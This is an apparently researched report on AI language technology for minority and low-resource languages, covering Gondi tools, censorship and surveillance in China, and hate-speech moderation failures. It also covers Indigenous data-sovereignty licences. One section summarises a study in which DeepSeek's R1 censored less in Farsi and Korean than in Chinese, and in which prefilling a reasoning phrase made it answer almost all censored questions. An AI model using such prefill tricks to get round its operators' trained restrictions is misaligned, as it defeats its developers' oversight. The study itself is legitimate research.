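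The telephone service reached voters in Dantewada, a rural district in the state of Chhattisgarh, before a local election. Callers heard a recorded message in Gondi about voting, then took a quiz and earned phone credit if they answered every question correctly. Of 557 callers, 313 eventually got every answer right, 104 of them on their first call. This suggests most callers understood the message, although the team did not measure what they knew beforehand. A follow-up survey found that 22 of 113 users could not vote because they lacked a voter card, which language technology would not fix. Only about 8% of users were women. The average number of callers fell from 48 a day to four once the team stopped recruiting.

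The books are the other clear benefit. In ten days, 20 volunteers translated 230 children's books from Hindi into Gondi, and the project printed copies for primary schools. Bilingual volunteers explained the Hindi, and people who spoke only Gondi helped find the right words.

The translation model was a more modest success. Volunteers and staff supplied some 60,000 translations, but fewer than half were usable. When the team paid people per sentence, quality fell, and some of the most careful translators left because others earned more for worse work. Three Gondi speakers gave the finished model's translations an average of 63 out of 100, close to the 65 they gave the volunteers' book translations, but they judged only a small sample. The training data also mixed at least three dialects, so the output did not fully suit speakers of any one.

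The model also translated better into Hindi than into Gondi, the direction Gondi speakers need more. One version scored 31 on BLEU when translating into Hindi but only 14 into Gondi. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but larger systems show the same pattern, so they help outsiders read a small language sooner than they help its speakers read other languages.

Dialect differences also made the dictionary less useful. Gondi has as many as eight words for water. The compilers looked for a common standard, which most participants wanted, but a child who speaks only Gondi may know just the local word. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the result, promoted as everyone's language, "became nobody's language". They suggest that a thesaurus listing all the variants would have been more useful to teachers.

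The project's app also offered stories and news in Gondi, but few people used them. Most of the app's users were bilingual and could already find much more in Hindi. People who speak only Gondi needed this material most but were less likely to own a suitable phone.

India's government has since taken up the work on a larger scale. In September 2025, its Ministry of Tribal Affairs launched Adi Vaani, a translation app with Gondi among its first four languages. According to Vikaspedia's *Adi Vaani*, the app builds partly on Meta's No Language Left Behind, so a public model has already helped bring a service to speakers of small languages. IANS's *AI-powered 'Adi Vaani' bridging digital divide for tribal communities* (2026) reports that the app now translates text in nine tribal languages and offers speech translation, video subtitles and over 300 language primers.

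Few people use Adi Vaani so far. The government counts about 35,000 downloads and 6,500 monthly users, in a country with more than 100 million members of officially recognised tribes. That is a tiny number, even though many of them do not speak any of the nine languages. These figures also don't measure how good the translations are or show what people do with them. By October 2026, state research institutes had contributed about 1.4 million sentences but only about 300 hours of speech, against a target of 100 hours for each of the project's 13 languages. The shortage of speech matters most because many of the people Adi Vaani is meant for cannot easily read.

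### What speakers ask for

People often say they prefer their own language even when they know a larger one. *Text, talk, screen*, a review of mobile-phone projects on cervical cancer in Africa, cites a study in western Kenya in which 61% of women preferred to receive test results in Dholuo rather than English or Swahili. In another study, in Ghana, 81% of participants preferred WhatsApp audio messages in Fante or Akan. These preferences are stronger evidence for services in local languages than for AI, because a nurse can record a standard message once. AI becomes necessary when patients want to ask their own questions.

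Speakers of endangered languages may want different things from AI than other speakers do. *Not always about you* (Liu, Hatcher and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 23 language teachers from four Indigenous communities in North America about writing, speech recognition, learning apps, software that processes video, and software that splits words into meaningful parts. Most teachers thought each of these could be useful. All but one said so of learning apps, and 19 said so of speech recognition.

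Unlike many researchers, the teachers wanted the tools to help them teach the language and hear the elders who speak it. They valued video because it shows a speaker's mouth, face and gestures. One teacher dismissed speech recognition as a way for linguists to fund their own projects, because "it doesn't create new speakers". The survey was informal and covered only a few committed teachers, so it does not show what other members of the communities want. But it suggests that a translation system would be a low priority for a language such as Karuk, which has about 25 speakers in California, nearly all of whom presumably know English.

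For No Language Left Behind, Meta's researchers interviewed mostly immigrants in rich countries, whose circumstances are very different from those of a Hausa trader who speaks no English. The trader might care more about prices and medical advice than about the visibility that some interviewees valued or the revival that the teachers wanted. Neither group's answers show what such a trader wants, although people in a similar position make up a large share of those who stand to gain from translation.

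Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, shows how speech recognition can help revive a language. It had decades of recordings of native speakers and far too few people to transcribe them. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech for it in ten days by reading phrases aloud. The broadcaster used this speech to train a recogniser that it reports is 92% accurate, and it controls the data under its own licence. With transcripts, a teacher can search the archive for an idiom or a story and play the original recording to a class.

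Errors in AI transcripts of elders' speech do little harm when listeners can correct the text against the recording. Liu and colleagues argue that even a recogniser with a word error rate of 40% can save work by producing a first draft. Mistakes do more harm if people start to treat the transcript as an authority on how the elders spoke.

### Bad translations that return as training data

Machine translation can also damage the written record of a small language. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 on Kenneth Wehr, who managed the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia. He found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of its articles. Many had used machine translation. Wehr eventually asked Wikipedia to close the edition, and its language committee agreed. Volunteers for four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60% of the articles in them were uncorrected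 machine translations.

Errors of this kind would hardly affect a model's English, because it is also trained on billions of correct sentences. But for a small language, Wikipedia may be one of the largest collections of text online. A model trained on a page of nonsense may produce more of it, which someone can then post as a new article. People learning the language may also copy the mistakes.

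*Translation and data ethics* cites research showing that a model's output gets worse and less varied when it trains on machine-made text without enough new human writing. That research did not measure the effect in Greenlandic or any other small language, so the size of the damage there is uncertain. Machine-made text can also help, as the success of back-translation shows. But back-translation turns human writing in the small language into English by machine, so most of the errors are in the English, whereas an uncorrected machine-translated Wikipedia article puts them in the small language itself.

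Translation software can add usable text in a language when editors correct its drafts. If they publish the drafts unread, speakers have to fix the errors, and a small community has few people to do that.

### Who gains?

Speakers gain most when a service tells them something they could not otherwise have learned. If a hospital replaces its Somali translators with software, it saves money but its patients get worse instructions. Patients have more to gain if the hospital uses the software only where it would otherwise have offered no translation, as long as the software translates well enough.

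Small languages bring companies little direct revenue, though health ministries and hospitals may pay for services that use the companies' models. Volunteers can also supply data that a company would otherwise have to buy. The Gondi volunteers mostly worked without pay because they wanted their language to survive. They received a dictionary and books in return, and Microsoft published the translation model for others to use.

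The state can also gain. Officials deliver services more cheaply when people understand them, and the ministry behind Adi Vaani can offer one app where it would struggle to hire interpreters. Hindustan Times' *Centre plans national repository to preserve tribal languages* (2026) reports that the ministry wants to turn Adi Vaani into a national repository of dictionaries and linguistic research. A single collection would help teachers and linguists, but it would also put much of the material that exists in these languages under one ministry's control.

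The police in Dantewada also had a use for Gondi. The region has had a Maoist insurgency for decades, and many of the insurgents speak the language. OrissaPOST's *Chhattisgarh cops learning ‘Gondi’ dialect to counter Naxalism* (June 2019) reported that 50 officers had begun a three-month course in it. The district's police chief said the course would help them understand intercepted conversations, question people and recruit informers, and also talk to residents and understand their feelings. The police were preparing their own dictionary, which he said would also help agricultural and education officials.

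Nothing suggests that the police used the project's dictionary or translation model. Mehta and colleagues hoped that supporting Gondi might help bring peace, because neglect of the language had helped the insurgents recruit. They also saw the telephone service's list of callers as a benefit, since it gave them hundreds of Gondi speakers they could invite to future workshops. In a district where the police were looking for informers, that list could also put the callers at risk.

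## Does leaving a language unsupported protect its speakers?

Leaving a language unsupported can protect its speakers for a while, mainly when many people are posting and the authorities don't yet know whom to watch. It does little to protect anyone the police already suspect. The lack of support may also have contributed to bans on Tibetan and Uyghur on Chinese platforms, and it makes hate speech harder to remove.

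Gazzetta's *Minority linguistic identities and AI* argues that people exchange information more freely in languages the authorities cannot effectively monitor. If a censor needs a rare and trusted reader for every post, most posts go unread. A new speech recogniser or translation model reduces the need for such readers, which is why Zaugg warned that language technology makes a community more legible. But this argument for obscurity assumes that a state will tolerate a language it cannot read and that it has to read what people write in order to control them, and neither assumption is reliably true.

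### Mongolian in 2020

The best evidence that leaving a language unsupported protects its speakers comes from Inner Mongolia. In summer 2020 the regional government announced that schools would teach literature, history and civic education in Mandarin instead of Mongolian. Thousands of people protested, and an estimated 300,000 students boycotted classes, according to *Save Our Mother Tongue* (2026), a study by the writers' organisation PEN America. The protesters organised largely on WeChat and Bainuu, a Mongolian-language social network.

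The traditional Mongolian script is awkward to type because its digital encoding works badly. *The Digitisation Odyssey of the Mongolian Script in Unicode* describes it as one of the few scripts in everyday use that still cannot be searched digitally. Many WeChat users therefore send each other pictures of text. Soyonbo Borjgin, a journalist who covered the protests, told Coda Story that the app's algorithms could not interpret these pictures. Protesters also exchanged long voice messages, and the police had too few translators to follow them all.

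Borjgin could not see how WeChat's systems worked, and the pictures did not always get past the censors. PEN America lists cartoons and photographs among the material that censors removed from WeChat, Bainuu and Douyin, China's version of TikTok. A censor who doesn't know Mongolian can still understand a video of workers tearing Mongolian lettering off a building.

The authorities also closed communication channels. On 23 August they shut down Bainuu, which had about 400,000 users. They disabled group discussions on WeChat, and on 2 September they cut off the internet in five cities for three days to a week. By October, the Southern Mongolian Human Rights Information Center, an advocacy group, estimated that police had taken 8,000 to 10,000 people into some form of custody. Obscurity probably helped the protests start, but it did not prevent the shutdowns or detentions.

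It may also have encouraged the state to invest in software that reads Mongolian. Borjgin later looked into a system at Inner Mongolia University that reads images of the script. Its lead researcher told him that the project had received state money, and Borjgin concluded that it was a security project. State funding is weak evidence of that, since a library would also want such a system to make old books searchable. But software can now turn printed Mongolian into text, and the best model on CMiLBench sorted most Mongolian texts correctly by subject. Pictures of printed text would probably protect protesters less today, although handwriting is harder for software to read.

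### Cantonese on Weibo

In November 2022, people in the locked-down city of Guangzhou cursed their officials in Cantonese on Weibo, a Chinese platform like Twitter. Yeung's CNN report, *Chinese are criticizing zero-Covid*, found that harsh posts had stayed up for days. *New National Covid Rules Spark Unrest in Guangzhou, Nerves in Shijiazhuang*, from the censorship monitor China Digital Times, explains that most censors don't know Cantonese. China Digital Times had also seen such posts stay up in September, and thought Weibo's software had trouble with the way people write Cantonese. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, some people had gone further and spelled out Cantonese in Roman letters.

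Tens of millions of people speak Cantonese, so China has plenty of people who could censor these posts. Weibo apparently hadn't assigned enough of them or adapted its filters. A company can close that kind of gap quickly once officials complain. Jean-François Dupré, a political scientist who studies language politics in Hong Kong, told CNN that the tactic could work "at least for some time".

The examples also exaggerate how well posting in Cantonese avoided censorship, because collections of surviving posts leave out those that censors deleted. A fairer test would be to publish the same complaints in Mandarin and Cantonese from similar accounts and compare how long they stay up.

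When people hide what they mean, censors also get fewer examples of dissent to train their filters on. The Carnegie Endowment calls this the "authoritarian data problem": the more tightly a state represses speech, the less dissent it can collect. The problem should be worse in a small language, which has fewer examples to begin with. But multilingual models may partly solve it for the censor, because a filter trained on banned posts in Chinese can probably detect some of the same ideas in Tibetan.

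### What DeepSeek's R1 avoids in different languages

Language models from China also censor less in some languages than in others. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used articles deleted by Chinese censors to draw up 96 categories of sensitive topics, then collected questions on these topics from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. They discarded questions that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, which removed requests that most chatbots would refuse. They put the remaining questions to R1 and kept the 10,030 it censored.

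All these questions were in English. The team then had GPT-4o translate them into three other languages, put them to R1 again and used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. R1 censored its answers to 99.6% of the questions in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. Almost all the censored answers skipped the model's usual reasoning and gave a stock statement praising China. R1 hardly ever refused outright.

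The censorship rate in English was 100% by design, since the team had kept only questions that R1 censored in English. R1's answers vary between attempts, so it might have answered some of these questions properly the second time even in English, and the gap between English and Farsi may be smaller than it looks. The gap between Chinese and Farsi is more reliable because the team translated the questions into both languages after selecting them, though translation errors could still explain part of it. Naseh and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that DeepSeek's censorship training emphasised some languages more than others. Lopez's test for ChinaTalk, in which models wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian, points to the same weakness.

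The result is only loosely relevant to surveillance. Korean and Farsi both have plenty of text online, so the study did not test a low-resource language. Like Lopez's test, it measured how a chatbot answers rather than what a censor can find. Someone who asks about the Tiananmen massacre in Farsi may get a franker answer, but whoever runs the chatbot can still record the question.

The choice of model also mattered more than the choice of language. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from the same company, censored 13% of the same questions in English. R1 gave full answers to 98% of them when the researchers made it start with a phrase that normally opens its reasoning.

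### Platforms that block whole languages

A platform that cannot check what people say in a language can stop them from using it. In Shen's *I helped build ByteDance's censorship machine*, a former employee of Douyin's parent company describes this happening around 2020. When moderators heard a livestreamer speaking a minority language or an unfamiliar dialect, they sent a warning to switch to Mandarin. If the streamer carried on, the moderators cut the stream, whatever its content.

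The moderators several times asked for software that would detect spoken Uyghur and end the stream automatically, so that nobody could blame them for missing something. ByteDance's engineers decided against it, partly because they had too little Uyghur data and partly because moderators already watched the most popular streams closely. The shortage of data therefore helped prevent one tool of censorship, but Uyghur speakers gained little because moderators could still cut them off by hand. Blocking a language also takes much less technology than monitoring what people say in it, because the software only has to identify the language.

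Other platforms restricted written Tibetan and Uyghur. Techdirt (2021) describes two cases from that November. The language-learning app Talkmate, which works with UNESCO, took down its Tibetan and Uyghur courses. Fergus Ryan, later lead author on *The party's AI*, typed comments in both languages on the video site Bilibili and got an error message saying they contained "sensitive information".

Platform bans on a language hurt people who speak no other. *Douyin's ban on the Tibetan language sparks concerns*, from the Tibetan Centre for Human Rights and Democracy, quotes a doctor who used to give medical advice on Douyin. He stopped because the platform's rules forced him to speak Chinese, which many of his elderly and nomadic patients could not follow. A trader with a team of more than fifty people said that 80% of his potential customers could not understand his broadcasts in Chinese. The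 International Campaign for Tibet, another advocacy group, could not establish when people had recorded the complaints now circulating, but said that restrictions on Tibetan had existed for years.

It is less clear how far poor technology caused these bans. The best evidence that it did is an apparent reply from Douyin in May 2024 to someone who asked why it rejected usernames in Tibetan. The company said its engineers had finally found a way to process Tibetan and that its "new review strategy no longer regards Tibetan as sensitive information". If the reply is genuine, better software let Tibetans use their own names and let Douyin check those names automatically. The reply doesn't show that Douyin lifted its restrictions on livestreams. Radio Free Asia's *No TokTok in Tibetan* reports that Douyin had neither announced nor explained its deletion of Tibetan posts.

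Other bans had little to do with technology. Talkmate, which had no need to moderate its own language courses, blamed "government policies" for their removal. In 2006, according to PEN America, an administrator told members of a Mongolian chat room to stop using Mongolian because they were Chinese citizens and their mother tongue should be Chinese. The host closed the room four days later. Under rules from June 2022, livestreamers must use the national common language, although a senior official said two months later that minorities faced "absolutely no obstacle" to using their own. With better software, a nervous company might allow Tibetan, but a policy meant to promote Mandarin would not change.

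### Control without reading

A state can also target people based on where they are and whom they know. Bamman and colleagues (2012), in *Censorship and deletion practices in Chinese social media*, checked 1.3 million Weibo messages and found that more than 16% had disappeared. The rate was over half for messages from Tibet, compared with about 12% for those from Beijing. Users, rather than censors, may have deleted some of these messages. Many of the messages from Tibet were probably in Chinese, so the study cannot show whether writing in Tibetan protected users. But posts from Tibet were already disappearing at a much higher rate long before anyone had a capable Tibetan language model.

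Chinese platforms also require users to register under their real names. In July 2025 the government introduced a nominally voluntary identity system for internet users, which makes it even harder to stay anonymous. Once the police know who belongs to a group chat, they can question its members without being able to read the messages. They also don't need to know the language to use cameras and phone records, as they already do in Xinjiang and Tibet.

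Poor support also drives people towards the language that the state monitors best, so their own language protects only the little they still say in it online. Because typing Mongolian is so difficult, many Mongolians in China mostly use the Mandarin internet, where filters are most accurate. A Tibetan trader who switches to Chinese to keep a livestream running also becomes easier to monitor.

### Hate speech that nobody removes

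Myanmar shows how a lack of language technology can hurt people without hindering the state. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred. Reuters reported the same year that Facebook had only two Burmese-speaking reviewers in early 2015. Fulcrum cites Myanmar as a stark example of how systems trained mainly on English miss harmful posts in other languages and remove harmless ones.

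Burmese is the majority language of Myanmar, so the government could easily read it. Facebook, which could have removed the incitement, struggled with the language. When officials speak a low-resource language themselves, leaving it unsupported mostly hides speech from foreign companies and researchers.

BSR, a consultancy that Meta hired to review its conduct during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza, found that the company had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, relative to the number of users. One likely reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Hebrew speakers, whose language had less support, avoided some censorship, but those who incited violence also avoided removal. Meta's reviewers may also not have understood the dialect of the Arabic posts they received.

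The same two kinds of error occur in other languages. For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 specialists who work on detecting harmful content, or on language tools more generally, in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Most were native speakers of one of these languages, and four worked at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. The interviews provide no error rates, but they do provide a good explanation of why the systems fail.

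Some failures come from a lack of money and access to data. Specialists said that companies invest little in moderation for poorer markets and have cut off the data that outside researchers used to study hate speech. A Quechua linguist said that when local experts approached Google, the company proposed that they work for free.

Other failures come from the language itself. Many systems trim words to a root before analysing them, so that different forms of a word count as one. In Tamil, this can turn a word common in sexual harassment into the word for "sprout", so the abuse goes undetected. Text that mixes languages is also hard to analyse, because software often mistakes Tamil or Swahili written in Roman letters for English.

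People who spread hatred use coded language, as dissidents do. A Swahili researcher said that during Kenya's election violence of 2007–08, people used the word *madoadoa*, "spots", to stir up hatred. By the 2022 election they had switched to *sipangwi*, "I am not told what to do", from a popular song. A moderator who blocked every post containing the new word would also block posts about the song.

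### Why a filter for hate speech can find dissent

A simple text classifier shows why these two uses are hard to separate. It turns a post into a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ, which record such things as the words it contains. It then calculates a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b))

Each weight w determines how much one feature raises or lowers the score, and b shifts every score up or down. During training, the program adjusts the weights until posts people have labelled "remove" score close to 1 and the rest score close to 0. The formula is the same for any subject, so the labels alone determine whether the classifier finds calls for violence or criticism of the governor.

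In a small language, producing useful numbers is often the harder task. The Tamil error occurs at this stage, before the classifier is trained to detect harassment. Someone who fixes it to protect women from abuse also improves any other classifier that uses the same numbers, including one for political speech. A censor would still need labelled examples of dissent, but moderators on Chinese platforms create one whenever they delete a political post.

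ByteDance moderated political speech with the same system it used for other content. Software transcribed every livestream and checked the transcript against a constantly updated list of sensitive words, while other models flagged livestreams for human review. A former employee said that most deleted material was pornography, cursing and the like, and that political speech was a tiny share. Before sensitive anniversaries, the company gave its moderators a special list of terms.

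Chinese law also combines the two purposes. Content rules that PEN America quotes prohibit, in a single item, "inciting ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination, or destroying ethnic unity". If a platform trained one classifier on everything it had deleted under this item, the classifier would learn to put racist insults and complaints about Mandarin-only schooling in the same category.

For this reason, Arzu Geybulla, an Azerbaijani journalist who specialises in digital censorship, opposes training AI to moderate posts in Azerbaijani. She told Coda Story that the government already jails people for what they say online and that better automatic flagging would make this worse. She wants companies to hire human moderators instead. People would also understand context better. In Azerbaijan, "Armenian" is often used as an insult against dissidents but is harmless in most other sentences. Her proposal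 would slow down censors, but it would also delay the removal of incitement, and in a crisis like Myanmar's a small team could fall days behind.

### Who benefits, and for how long

Leaving a language unsupported protects ordinary speakers much more than known activists. In the earlier hypothetical, ten reviewers who chose messages at random would read one in 2,000, so most speakers would have little to fear. But police seldom choose at random. Tsogjil, a Mongolian activist arrested in 2019, ran at least five WeChat groups with nearly 2,500 members. If each member sent two messages a day, ten reviewers could read everything in those groups without any software.

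Speakers also gain more from obscurity where blocking their language would be disruptive. Blocking Cantonese would anger tens of millions of people and disrupt business across southern China, whereas Douyin could block Tibetan without losing much revenue. So the small, distrusted minorities with the most reason to want obscurity are also the easiest to silence altogether.

How long the protection lasts depends mostly on how much the state wants to read the language. In Inner Mongolia it lasted weeks at most before the authorities closed the channels. Foreign developers can no longer protect Tibetan speakers much by leaving the language unsupported, because China has its own models. Tibetan Review's *Seminar discusses upgrading China’s first Tibetan-language AI model to promote ‘ethnic integration’* (2026) reports that China is working to improve them. The protection could last much longer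 for a language such as Tamasheq in Mali, where the state may depend on tools that others release. Even there, once such tools are available, the state can use them on any calls it has stored.

Speakers disagree about whether protection from surveillance justifies leaving their languages unsupported. Michael Running Wolf, who builds speech recognition for Indigenous American languages, told Coda Story that surveillance would be "a problem of success", because it would mean many people spoke the languages again. He said the Cheyenne Nation, his mother's people, wants little to do with outsiders and isn't currently interested in his systems, a position he considers healthy after generations of exploitation. Borjgin saw obscurity help the Mongolian protesters and expects the state to use better software against dissent. He still wants the script digitised, because he thinks a language that exists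 only in printed books will die out.

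## Can communities control how their language data are used?

Communities can control recordings and texts that they still hold, especially when companies or researchers need their cooperation to get them. They have much less control over material already online, and almost none over calls and messages that a state has collected. Indigenous peoples in several countries have written principles for governing data about themselves, and groups in New Zealand and Africa have drawn up licences based on similar ideas. Of three such licences for language data and tools, only the Māori one is known to forbid surveillance.

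### From individual consent to collective control

After a speaker signs a consent form, a project records her voice and, under open-data norms, publishes the recording for anyone to use. But the recording also helps software process the speech of her neighbours, who have not given consent. Supporters of data sovereignty, a people's right to govern data about them, want the group to have a say as well.

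First Nations, the Indigenous peoples of Canada other than the Inuit and Métis, worked out an early version in 1998 while planning a health survey. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* explains the four parts:

- Ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information.
- Control covers every stage of research, from planning to managing the results.
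- Access means that First Nations can get data about themselves wherever it is held, and can decide who else may see it.
- Possession is physical control of the data.

The committee that drafted the principles began with the first three and soon added possession. Possession matters most for surveillance, because a community with the only copy of its recordings can refuse a request for them. Liu and colleagues imagine a community without that option. A professor recorded dozens of hours of its elders' speech, then stopped giving the community copies. When a company offers to make learning apps in exchange for ownership of the language data, the community refuses, partly because of its experience with the professor and partly because the government had tried to destroy the language a few generations earlier.

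According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre, Western law has no concept of a community's rights in its information. First Nations have therefore passed their own privacy laws, set up committees to review research and signed data-sharing agreements.

*Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), from Te Mana Raraunga, a network of Māori researchers and advocates, defines Māori data as digital or digitisable information about or from Māori people, their language, culture, resources or environments. Under these principles, individual and group rights must be balanced, and in some contexts the group's rights prevail. Māori decide which data are open and which are restricted, and data should stay in New Zealand whenever possible. If people have given only loosely defined consent, stronger governance must compensate. This rule suits language data well because nobody can foresee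 every use of a recording.

The CARE principles are the international version. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) was a response to FAIR, a standard for open science under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR describes the data, while CARE concerns the people the data describe:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the data.
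- Authority to control: they have both individual and collective rights to free, prior and informed consent.
- Responsibility: anyone who works with the data has to show how it supports the people concerned.
- Ethics: those people's own view of benefits and harms counts, including harm from future uses.

CARE's clause on future harm comes closest to addressing surveillance. It would require anyone who publishes a speech collection to consider how police might use it in ten years. CARE also calls for notes attached to the data that record its origin, purpose and any limits on reuse. These would help a careful researcher, but a police engineer could ignore them.

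The Global Indigenous Data Alliance updated its guidance in July 2025 with *CARE Directs Us Home*, which calls CARE a minimum standard, gives a community's own rules priority over it, and offers it as a starting point to communities that have none. The document also applies CARE to previously collected data, which is important because so many recordings of Indigenous speech are in archives. An archive can still restrict those recordings, but nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded.

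None of these principles is a law. CARE draws on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which supports Indigenous authority over cultural heritage, including languages, but is not a binding treaty. Even New Zealand, where Māori data sovereignty has unusually strong support, has no law on it, and the country's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy rights (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*).

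Recent efforts to change this have relied on persuasion. Taiuru (2025) noted that New Zealand's AI strategy mentioned neither the Treaty of Waitangi, the country's founding agreement with Māori, nor the principles of Māori data sovereignty. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) reports that a body working for tribal leaders then published its own framework in October and urged government agencies to adopt it. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission sides with the leaders in *AI and Digital Technologies*, calling Māori data sovereignty "foundational to any national approach".

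### Te Hiku Media's guardianship licences

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that built its own speech recogniser, has the strictest terms. It applies *kaitiakitanga*, roughly "guardianship", to its software as well as its recordings. Its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the interface through which other programs can use its language tools. The broadcaster may grant access to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values.

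Kukutai lists the forbidden uses: surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty. Everyone who wants access must first sign a legally binding agreement not to do these things, but they do not have to hand over their own data. Anyone who submits a recording remains its guardian and can choose whether to let Te Hiku use it to improve the service.

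Without the ban on building collections, a customer could send thousands of hours of speech to the recogniser, keep the transcripts and use them to train a copy. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers a related service, also forbids using that service to build Māori datasets or language models.

Te Hiku could sue a customer who broke the agreement, but cutting off the customer's access is probably more useful. It can do this because customers send recordings to its interface and never receive the underlying model. Anthropic and OpenAI can likewise ban accounts, but all three organisations have to notice the misuse first. A customer who submits a hundred intercepted calls labelled as radio interviews might go undetected.

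This control also limits Māori developers, who need Te Hiku's approval to build something new and depend on it to keep the service running. Te Hiku accepts these limits because it thinks that richer outsiders have the resources to benefit from freely available tools, while most Māori do not. Some public bodies have also accepted its terms. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* describes a New Zealand government lab that uses the guardianship licence by default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission.

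### The Nwulite Obodo licence

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, is a public licence that charges richer users more. The lawyers Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino developed it in 2024 with African dataset creators. In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (2025), Okorie and Omino argue that ordinary open licences are unfair because they treat users with very different resources alike. A researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company may both download the same African recordings, but the company has the computers and engineers to turn them into a product first.

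Under the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, users in countries that the World Bank does not class as high-income can use, change and share the data without paying, but they must credit its creators and release modified versions under the same licence. Koros and Ogonjo (2025), in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, add that these users may pass the data on only within Africa and other developing countries, and must check where a recipient is before sending it elsewhere. Users in high-income countries must provide a royalty or another benefit before using the data. The dataset's owner chooses the benefit, which could be computing power, training or a part in developing the product.

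Koros and Ogonjo describe regional limits on commercial use under the licence, but Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, finds no general restriction on it in the legal text. In either case, the main difference between the licence's terms for rich and poor users is the duty to share benefits.

A user who breaks the licence's terms loses the right to use the data, but regains it by correcting the breach within 30 days. If the user keeps using the data without correcting the breach, the owner has to find out and take legal action. The Mozilla Foundation supported the licence's development and then commissioned an analysis from Tarkowski, who treats enforcement as an open question. A company's model does not come with a list of the recordings it was trained on, so an owner may never discover a breach. Okorie and Omino similarly complain that data owners struggle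 to prove damages under standard open licences.

Neither account mentions a ban on surveillance. As of April 2026 the licence also covered only one dataset, a collection of recordings in Dholuo, which about five million people in Kenya speak. The people who helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops, so they had more say than most contributors to speech collections. But they could not restrict older material, such as the Dholuo telephone conversations that American intelligence researchers had collected years earlier for the Babel programme.

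### The Esethu framework

The Esethu licence divides users by purpose and by whether they are African. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to ten hours of isiXhosa, a South African language, read aloud by eight people. Anyone may use the recordings for research and other non-commercial purposes. A business needs a separate agreement and must pay a fee, which the owners waive for African firms. A firm counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African.

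All proceeds must go towards recording more isiXhosa or, if the partners agree, other African languages. Speakers therefore benefit through paid work and better software rather than a share of each sale.

Rajab and colleagues project that this reinvestment could expand the collection from ten hours to 893 within a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% each quarter. Taken literally, these assumptions give total revenue of about 16% of the original cost over the year, enough for less than two more hours at the same price. Reaching 893 hours would take far more revenue or far cheaper recording. Paying speakers from licence fees is a sound idea, but this projection is not good evidence that it would pay for itself.

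The published terms do not mention surveillance. The research half of the licence is a standard Creative Commons one, so a user who breaks it loses the right to use the data, and the owner can sue. But a security service that trains a recogniser for its own officers might not be breaking it. The service sells nothing, so it could argue that its use is non-commercial, while a clinic that charges patients would need a commercial agreement.

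The table shows what four hypothetical users would owe, apart from crediting the creators and sharing modified versions on the same terms.

| User | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| American health company | A royalty or other benefit | A fee |
| Kenyan health company | Nothing | Nothing, but it must ask |
| Chinese company selling to police | Nothing | A fee |
| Malian intelligence service | Nothing | Probably nothing, and it need not ask |

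China gets NOODL's lighter terms because it is still an upper-middle-income country, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Mapped*. Tarkowski objects because China, like the United States, is home to some of the largest AI companies. Giving China these terms is also a problem for anyone worried about surveillance. If China became a high-income country, its users would have five years to comply before they were liable for infringement.

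Despite these results, the licences may still do their main job of stopping rich companies from taking African data and giving nothing back. But while wealth is a reasonable guide to who can afford to pay, it does little to predict who will spy on a minority, because repressive governments can be rich or poor. A ban on surveillance would therefore have to apply to every user, as Te Hiku's does.

The new licences could also make more data available to governments. Rajab and colleagues describe an earlier team that translated more than 5,000 sentences between English and Oshindonga, a Namibian dialect, but withheld them because no licence would have protected their creators. If a licence like Esethu persuades such a team to publish, speakers may get better software, but a security service can also download the sentences.

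### What a licence could stop

A licence can interfere with monitoring only when an agency needs data or software from somebody else. It cannot stop a government from intercepting calls, or restrict a model the government trains on them, as the Israeli army has done with Palestinian conversations. Nor can it stop a police officer from reading messages on a phone at a checkpoint.

Even when an agency wants outside data, one dataset may make little difference. Training on the Esethu recordings reduced the word error rate of an open-weight model from Meta on isiXhosa from 35.6% to 31.0% in the best version. An agency that respected the licence and did without the recordings would have a somewhat worse recogniser, but it would probably still be good enough for keyword search. Withholding data would matter more for a language that no public recogniser handles, or for recordings of casual conversation.

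Publishing the data under a restrictive licence gives much weaker protection than keeping it private. Anyone can copy a public file, and a foreign security service has little reason to fear a lawsuit from a Kenyan university. A court also cannot order the service to delete a model trained on the data if nobody outside the service knows that the model exists.

Private companies are easier to influence, because many have customers and assets in countries whose courts enforce contracts. A team from Alibaba and a Chinese defence-linked university adapted Whisper to Uyghur using volunteers' recordings from Common Voice. If those recordings had come with a ban on use for surveillance, Alibaba's lawyers might have advised against using them in a product for the police, though there is no evidence that the team planned one. The team also had other Uyghur recordings that it could have used instead.

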